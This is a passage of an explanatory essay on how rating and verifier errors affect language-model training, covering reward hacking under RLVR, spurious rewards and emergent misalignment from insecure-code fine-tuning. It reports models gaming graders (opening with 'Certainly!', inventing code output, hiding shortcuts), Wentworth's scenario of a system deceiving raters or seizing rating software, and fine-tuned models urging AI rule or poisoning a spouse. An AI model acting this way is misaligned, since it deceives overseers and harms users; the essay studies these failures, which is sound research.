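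A comment on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) gives an example of a systematic error. Most people will say there is no limit to what society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, although no society could act on that answer.

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, describes how training on human ratings could favor a dishonest system over an honest one. The honest system compares its statements with what it believes, while the other compares them with what the user believes. The two rules are about equally simple, but the second predicts ratings better because users sometimes rate true statements low and false ones high.

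In the dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why a small, predictable error should be fatal instead of just losing some value. John Wentworth accepts that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere. He worries about situations where ratings are wildly wrong, because a powerful system would seek them out. It might arrange for the raters to see only pleasing snapshots of the world, or take over the software that records their ratings.

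Tyre objects that training would punish such plans, and that a system might learn a simple rule against harming people before it understood in detail how ratings work. Wentworth replies that a system aiming for high ratings would avoid these plans in a simulation because real raters were watching, but the same aim would favour them outside it. Tyre finds this plausible but remains doubtful about using such arguments to predict advanced AI.

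How rating errors affect a model's values depends largely on whether training produces a system that aims for ratings at all. Wentworth stresses that Yudkowsky's point concerns what happens if it does. Tyre suspects that GPT-4 is closer to a collection of overlapping habits. *What Values May an AI Learn?* grants that current language models mostly behave well probably in part because they start from human text, but it suggests that this influence may fade as reinforcement learning increases.

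Sycophancy is good evidence for the first half of the argument, since raters make predictable errors and models learn them. It is much weaker evidence for the second half. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, stronger selection reduced sycophancy on most prompts, and OpenAI recognised its mistake within days. But OpenAI could recover because people could see what had gone wrong. The argument assumes that, with a far more capable system, people could not see the problem or could not act on it.

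### Mistake or preference?

Removing raters' errors requires knowing which choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't work this out from behaviour alone, even if they can predict everything a person will do.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes any irrationality. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Consider a chess player who often loses. At least four explanations predict exactly the same moves:

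| What the player wants (R) | How the player chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To win | Imperfectly, with typical human mistakes |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these moves | By always doing the opposite of what would satisfy the want |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |

Watching more games doesn't help the observer choose between explanations of the player's behavior, because they all predict the same moves. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the observer does on the player's behalf, some reward function would make it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

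Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The last three explanations take little more than a list of the player's moves to describe, so they are among the simplest. The sensible explanation takes a longer program, because it must separate the wish to win from a realistic account of human error. Reversing both the planner and the wants gives an explanation with the opposite wants that is about as simple as the original. This part of the result is less rigorous than the rest because program length depends on the programming language, and this part holds only for what they call reasonable languages.

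An observer must get around this result by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people want or how they fall short. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula is based on this assumption about raters, and under it every consistent leaning counts as a preference. Other methods assume particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimate them together with what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions a machine could use.

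*AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) summarises work by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman that recommends teaching AI from data explicitly labelled as preferences. They warn that a system that learns people's irrationalities can exploit them without giving people anything of value in return. Someone must still decide which data to label as preferences. If a person enjoys a flattering answer and later regrets it, the two judgements conflict, and treating the later one as the person's preference is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

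### When a stronger model corrects its supervisor

When people can't judge a model's work reliably, the model should ideally learn from their judgements without learning their mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed studying this with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on only the weak model's labels and checked whether it did better than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. If the supervisor scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels scored 90%, a student that scored 75% after training on the supervisor's labels would have recovered half the gap.

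One explanation is that the student already learned what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Another is that the student can't imitate every mistake. If the supervisor's labels scatter randomly around the correct straight line and the student can fit only straight lines, the student will average out the scatter and come closer to the truth. But if the supervisor's errors tilt the line, the student can copy the tilt exactly.

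*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of this result, which goes back to Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.10. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore helps in this setting, but the proofs often assume that the student can represent the truth. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that such theory is often abstract and doesn't guarantee that practical training will produce the benefit.

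Larger students can usually imitate more mistakes, so they may need some other restraint. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites work that relies on stopping training early or on regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. Both help mainly against random errors, and neither is likely to remove a simple, consistent error such as a preference for agreement.

The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one. One supervisor might mislabel 10% of examples, always of the same recognisable kind, and another might mislabel 30% at random. With enough data, a student of the first will reach about 90% accuracy, while a student of the second could approach 100%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a supervisor's worth depends on which of its errors the student inherits, so the best supervisor can differ from one student to another.

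A student model can also rely partly on its own judgement. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Burns and colleagues proposed a loss that reinforces the strong student's confidence in its own predictions. The paper emphasises finding out whether the student already knows an answer. This should help on factual questions where the student knows more than its supervisor. It offers less protection against sycophancy, because Yang and colleagues found high sycophancy scores before any training on comparisons, and a model that is already sycophantic would remain so if it trusted its own inclinations.

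### Raters who want different things

Raters also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that 60% of choices favour a short answer over a detailed one. This could be because everyone prefers the short answer but presses the wrong button 40% of the time, or because 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. If the two answers start out equally likely, setting β to 10 makes the model give the short one 98% of the time. That suits everyone in the first case, but 40% of people in the second wanted the detailed answer.

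Asking each person the same question twice would tell the groups apart. If the slips are independent, people in the first group would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, while those in the second always would. This matters for measuring data quality because agreement between different raters can't distinguish the two groups. A method that treats minority answers as noise would damage the second group's data by deleting the real preferences of 40% of its people.

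More data from the same population would measure more accurately how its preferences are split, but wouldn't show whose preference should prevail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that measured preferences depend on who the raters are and what judgement they must make. Their grading scheme puts religious and value-based claims in a separate category instead of marking them true or false. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

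One response is to adapt the model to each user, but this can make sycophancy worse. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation came from a different user. A long analytical text slightly lowered it.

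## What happens when an automatic grader makes mistakes?

Developers now train models using programs that check solutions to mathematics problems or run code. These automatic graders avoid human disagreement about which of two answers is better, but they too are sometimes wrong. Random errors slow training, but it still favours correct answers as long as the grader accepts them more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors can do more harm, especially when the grader accepts a kind of wrong answer that the model can learn to produce.

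### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a question and a program called a verifier gives the answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. A mistake in the answer key can produce both.

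Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

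### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random verifier errors only slow learning or can also reverse it. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share p of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the average reward is

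q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR

and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct answer earns TPR on average, so its average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ. For a wrong answer it is (FPR − q)/σ. Substituting q gives

correct answer: p × (TPR − FPR)/σ

wrong answer: −(1 − p) × (TPR − FPR)/σ

Both expressions contain J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. Everything else in them is positive, so the sign of J determines whether training favours correct answers or wrong ones. J also equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and Natarajan and colleagues divide by this quantity in their corrected loss for noisy labels.

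A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, so J is 0.5. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, q is 0.45 and σ is about 0.50. A correct answer then has an average advantage of 0.50, half of what it would be with a perfect verifier. The table compares this verifier with three others on the same question.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Average advantage, correct answer | Average advantage, wrong answer |
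|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 60% | −0.3 | −0.30 | +0.30 |

Rad and colleagues conclude that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps but reaches the same final accuracy. Their equation for the share of wrong answers is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Solving it for this example shows that the factor of two holds only near the halfway point. Reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 1% takes about five times as many. False negatives cause most of the extra delay. When nearly every answer is correct, a perfect verifier's rare rejections stand out and have a large effect, but a verifier that also rejects 30% of correct answers hides them among false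 alarms.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Python tasks and added random errors to the grading. J is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. A positive J doesn't help with a question that the model never answers correctly, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

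The derivation assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same chance of passing, and that all wrong answers have the same chance as each other. It also applies to one question at a time, so J can be negative for some questions even if its average across the dataset is close to 1. For example, if the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong ones that match the key.

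*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harm from a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever gives the key's answer. If it never does, all its rewards are zero and the question is merely wasted. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, learns from every wrong label.

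### Large gains from wrong answers

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training a model on wrong answer keys had made it much better, even though such training should make a model worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

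| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer chosen as the key | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues got the wrong answer keys by having the model answer the training questions repeatedly and keeping the questions where its most common answer was wrong. The same rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them.

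They attributed the gain to a habit from pretraining that training had brought out. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the others. With spurious rewards, the share rose above 90%. When they rewarded only well-formatted answers without Python, the gain disappeared. With wrong answer keys, most of the gain survived the same restriction, so the coding habit can't be the whole explanation.

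The gain from coin-flip rewards is harder to explain, because both J and the average advantage are zero. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72, so clipping limits only its decreases. Random updates can therefore make already probable tokens more probable. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output. Rad and colleagues' equation omits clipping because its effect is negligible when training steps are small.

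### Correct answers among the wrong ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. These false negatives put correct answers into the "wrong" dataset.

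Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection to find and remove the correct keys. They discarded 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems. If only 16.4% of the keys had been correct, a sample of 20 would rarely have contained eight correct ones, so the cleaned set may still contain some correct keys.

Training on the cleaned wrong answer keys gave accuracy 8.5–10% lower than training on correct ones, depending on the benchmark, and no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

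Zhu and Kang consider the earlier findings invalid. Their results do refute the claim that wrong answers are nearly as useful as correct ones, but training on the cleaned wrong keys still improved the model's first attempts. When given several attempts per problem, however, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. Training had made some of its existing answers more frequent without extending what it could solve. A high training reward is also poor evidence of learning. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys came from the model's own frequent mistakes.

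Replacing keys with random numbers did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model. This is surprising, since a model should rarely match a random key and so should learn little from it. One possible reason is that rare matches have a large effect. If only one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9.

### Had the model seen the test?

MATH-500 has been public for years, so some of the gains may come from memorization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model completed the text of any problem.

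Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, coin-flip rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. These verifiers have J values of 1, 0 and −1, so the results match Rad and colleagues' prediction. Part of the gain on MATH-500 was also a measurement artefact, because the official chat format had lowered the untrained model's score and training largely reversed that drop.

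Arithmetic is a narrower task than competition mathematics, so its results can't show that memory explains the whole effect. But the two explanations are compatible. Shao and colleagues found that the model stopped writing code when they retold familiar problems as different stories, which suggests that the habit of writing code is tied to remembered material. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the switch to memorised answers to particular layers of the network. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

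### The cost of real errors in a database dataset

Wrong answer keys in real datasets come from human mistakes rather than a model's guesses. Zhu and Kang tested the effect of these mistakes with BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should return the answer. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions.

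Zhu and Kang found that the models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate on a test set in which others had already corrected 161 of 498 examples. Without those corrections, the test would have penalised models for correct queries and made the two versions harder to compare.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, because the same answer might pass one time and fail the next. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers whose errors depend on what the answer contains. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

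Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, because a correct answer in an acceptable form was still rewarded more than a wrong one. OLMo avoided the penalty without changing the behaviour behind it. Similarly, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

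False positives had more varied results. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", even if the answer was wrong. The models learned to begin with "Certainly!" and otherwise worked through the sums much as before. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the advantages fell to zero and accuracy plateaued below its usual level. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write code they could not run and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

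The overall error rate doesn't predict such a collapse. Suppose a model writes Python-style answers 10% of the time and gets 5% of them right, compared with 22% of its other answers. A verifier that accepts every correct answer, plus anything containing "python", has a false-positive rate of about 12% and a J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.88. Training favours the Python style because it always earns the reward, while other answers earn it only 22% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls from 20% towards 5%, although J never becomes negative. If Python-style answers had been right 30% of the time, accuracy would have risen to 30% and stalled there.

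Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. In tests with many three-token triggers, frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while frequent triggers with a positive one tended to lead to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded before they did any harm.

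The effect of a trigger therefore also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues had rewarded every answer containing "python" in one of their own experiments. This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose Python-style answers were right more often than their other answers. Most other models gained little.

Reducing the number of false positives can even make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum, and training reached a plateau. They then halved the range to cover only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. With the full range, errors on the two sides had roughly cancelled out.

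Occasional accurate grading can help. Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. The trigger usually remained, but alongside correct reasoning.

### Do leaky tests cause the same damage?

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors by hand, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a popular set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Many programs that pass these tests fail an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, five times with the original tests as the verifier and five times with the extended tests. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

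Training with the original tests produced 8.37 percentage points more reward than training with the extra tests, but no measurable difference in ability. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the analysis ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models showed similar patterns of false positives.

The errors were persistent, since a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. Zhang examined all 2,821 answers that had earned a reward and then failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong programs, and most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with any rewarded answer, the extra tests rejected every rewarded answer, so training reinforced only answers that failed them. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded answers hardly changed,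 from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake.

The results most likely differed from those of the "python" experiment because these errors had no common trigger. In the largest group of persistent errors that Zhang checked, all 55 wrong programs were different. A mistake that passes the tests for one task usually fails those for another, so the model had no general trick to learn. The experiment lasted only 400 steps and used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might find a trick that works across many tasks, such as detecting the tests and returning the expected outputs.

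Grader errors of this kind are at least easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training.

### Are errors independent within a group?

Comparing several answers to a question should reduce the effect of random grading errors, but only if the errors are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey research, eight such answers are worth only

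8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. Answers to the same question often share a notation, so a verifier that can't read one is likely to misread the others. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers with square roots and almost zero for answers with units.

Xin cautions that the correlation may also reflect how hard each question is, because errors that are independent within every question would still look correlated once easy and hard questions were pooled. The practical harm is also uncertain. If the verifier rejects a whole group of correct answers, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that question rather than learning something false. When Xin compared four rule-based verifiers, switching from one to another reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Shared errors therefore make J a less reliable guide to the speed of learning, but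 this evidence doesn't show that they change the direction of learning.

### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, an algorithm can adjust the rewards, much as Natarajan and colleagues adjusted the loss for noisy labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

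corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

For the verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. A correct answer then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

In ordinary GRPO, however, this correction has no effect. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step.

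Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights accepted answers by that rate, here 0.3, and rejected answers by the rate minus 1, here −0.7. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which makes correct ones more probable.

To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

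| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| Language model as the only verifier | 29.6% |
| Rule-based verifier | 41.1% |
| Rule-based verifier, with rechecking | 39.3% |
| Rule-based verifier, with rechecking and forward correction | 43.1% |

The language model's poor result fits the evidence that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model verifiers accepted 35–67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model can learn to use such an opening as easily as it can learn to use "Certainly".

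Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction didn't make up for wrong answer keys, even when given the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, neither it nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1–7.3% below training on correct keys. On BIRD's real errors, the correction gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy stayed 5.1–16.3% below training on the corrected examples.

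The correction depends only on whether the verifier accepted an answer, and it always gives accepted answers more weight than rejected ones. If the key for a question is wrong, the verifier accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one. Any correction of this kind therefore still gives more weight to the wrong answer to that question, even if it uses the right average error rates.

Cai and colleagues did find that their corrections helped when errors depended on an answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. J was therefore at least 0.35 for each format, so accepted answers were more likely to be correct than rejected ones. Average accuracy after training was 31.9% with the forward correction and 17.6% without it. The uncorrected model therefore ended below its starting score of 20.3%,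 which Rad and colleagues' rule doesn't explain.

Repairing a wrong key requires other information about the question. Yang and colleagues, who distinguished wrong keys that a model can reproduce from those it can't, use the model's own answers. Their method replaces a key when the model's most common answer has stayed the same and become steadily more frequent during training. When half the keys were replaced with strings that the model would never produce, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. It relies on the model learning enough from questions with correct keys to solve the mislabelled ones. If the model gives the same wrong answer more and more often, the method can replace a correct key with that answer.

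## Can a little bad data change a model's character?

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The leading explanation is that the training strengthens a general character, or persona, that would produce such examples. The effect varies widely between models and tests. Mixing in ordinary data often stops it from showing up in standard tests, but it can persist in situations that resemble the bad examples.

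### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits learned in training, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They took 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The two main models they fine-tuned on these pairs were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

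When the team asked one fine-tuned model to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its alignment 40. When they then asked it everyday questions, it said that AIs should rule the world and advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm.

To measure the effect, the team had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the team had registered in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect,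 and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

Betley's team also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment. Since the second contained the same code as the original, the code alone can't explain the effect. The team hypothesized that the apparent intent matters, because giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice.

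Later tests have weakened this conclusion. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and worded their test questions like requests for class materials. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code almost never did. GPT-4o stayed near zero. In a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found no benefit from the teaching version. The model gave misaligned answers in 4.5–8.0% of cases after training on that version, compared with 1.8–5.2% after training on the original data. The stated purpose clearly made a difference in the first experiments, but it doesn't reliably prevent the effect.

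### Inferring a character from its work

According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Web text has many kinds of author, so predicting it well requires being able to imitate helpful experts, fraudsters and film villains. Fine-tuning then changes how likely the model is to imitate each character, roughly as evidence changes the odds of competing explanations.

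Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of a helpful assistant over a malicious one, and that the helpful assistant leaves an unmentioned security hole in 5% of its programs and the malicious one in 50%. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so after three examples the two characters are about equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay the same. Real training shifts the balance far more slowly. The flaws could also come from an incompetent but well-meaning programmer, which may be one reason why most of the fine-tuned model's answers remained harmless.

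In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurd advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million separate features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice and artificially strengthened each one.

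The feature with the greatest effect responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other top features relate to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence using reinforcement learning. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, an extreme case of the faulty verifiers in the previous section. The models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and conveys almost nothing about how a villain talks. Some referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. This suggests that the character was already available and that training only had to select it.

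In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested the persona account against a rival in which no character is involved and the parameter changes that serve the narrow task just happen to affect other behaviour too. Nadaf had the model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern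 of the same size had no effect. Adding the first pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

The two accounts also predict different results when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. Bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one, and it caused more misalignment than the by-product account could explain. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. This makes the complete disappearance of misalignment less impressive, because a model that learns nothing from bad examples can't generalise from them.

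### Lost safety training, strange data and crude data

Two results count against the idea that fine-tuning merely erases the safety training that made a model polite. Betley's team compared their insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version.

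Another possibility is that any sufficiently strange data can cause emergent misalignment. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), J Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 answers that were correct and harmless but always about excrement. For example, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement was "Dog poo". The model occasionally gave harmful answers, including one that encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can itself produce 1–2% misaligned answers. Bostock then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it was less harmful. Claude had written the crude answers, so subliminal learning from a related model is an unlikely cause.

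The model initially assigned lower probability to the crude answers than to the ordinary ones, with a starting loss of about 6 nats against 3, so training also had to change it more. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) tests whether this difference, rather than the crudeness, explains the misalignment. It reworded the answers in a mystical style, for example "Doctor, patient, and stool sample are one knowing examining itself." The starting loss was even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model did not become misaligned to the same degree, so a high starting loss alone does not explain the effect.

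Swearing in the training data also seems to have an effect. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes training a model on helpful answers that had been rewritten with vulgar language and screened by two models for other faults.

These results fit the persona account, since people who swear at strangers or bring up excrement may well behave differently in other ways. But the account can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Commenters on Bostock's post offered two nearly opposite explanations. One was that models have learned too little about how a safe assistant talks, so further training easily disrupts it. The other was that they have learned it so well that a crude answer must come from an "evil version of ChatGPT". A stronger test would be to predict from a dataset alone which character will emerge.

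### One bad character or several?

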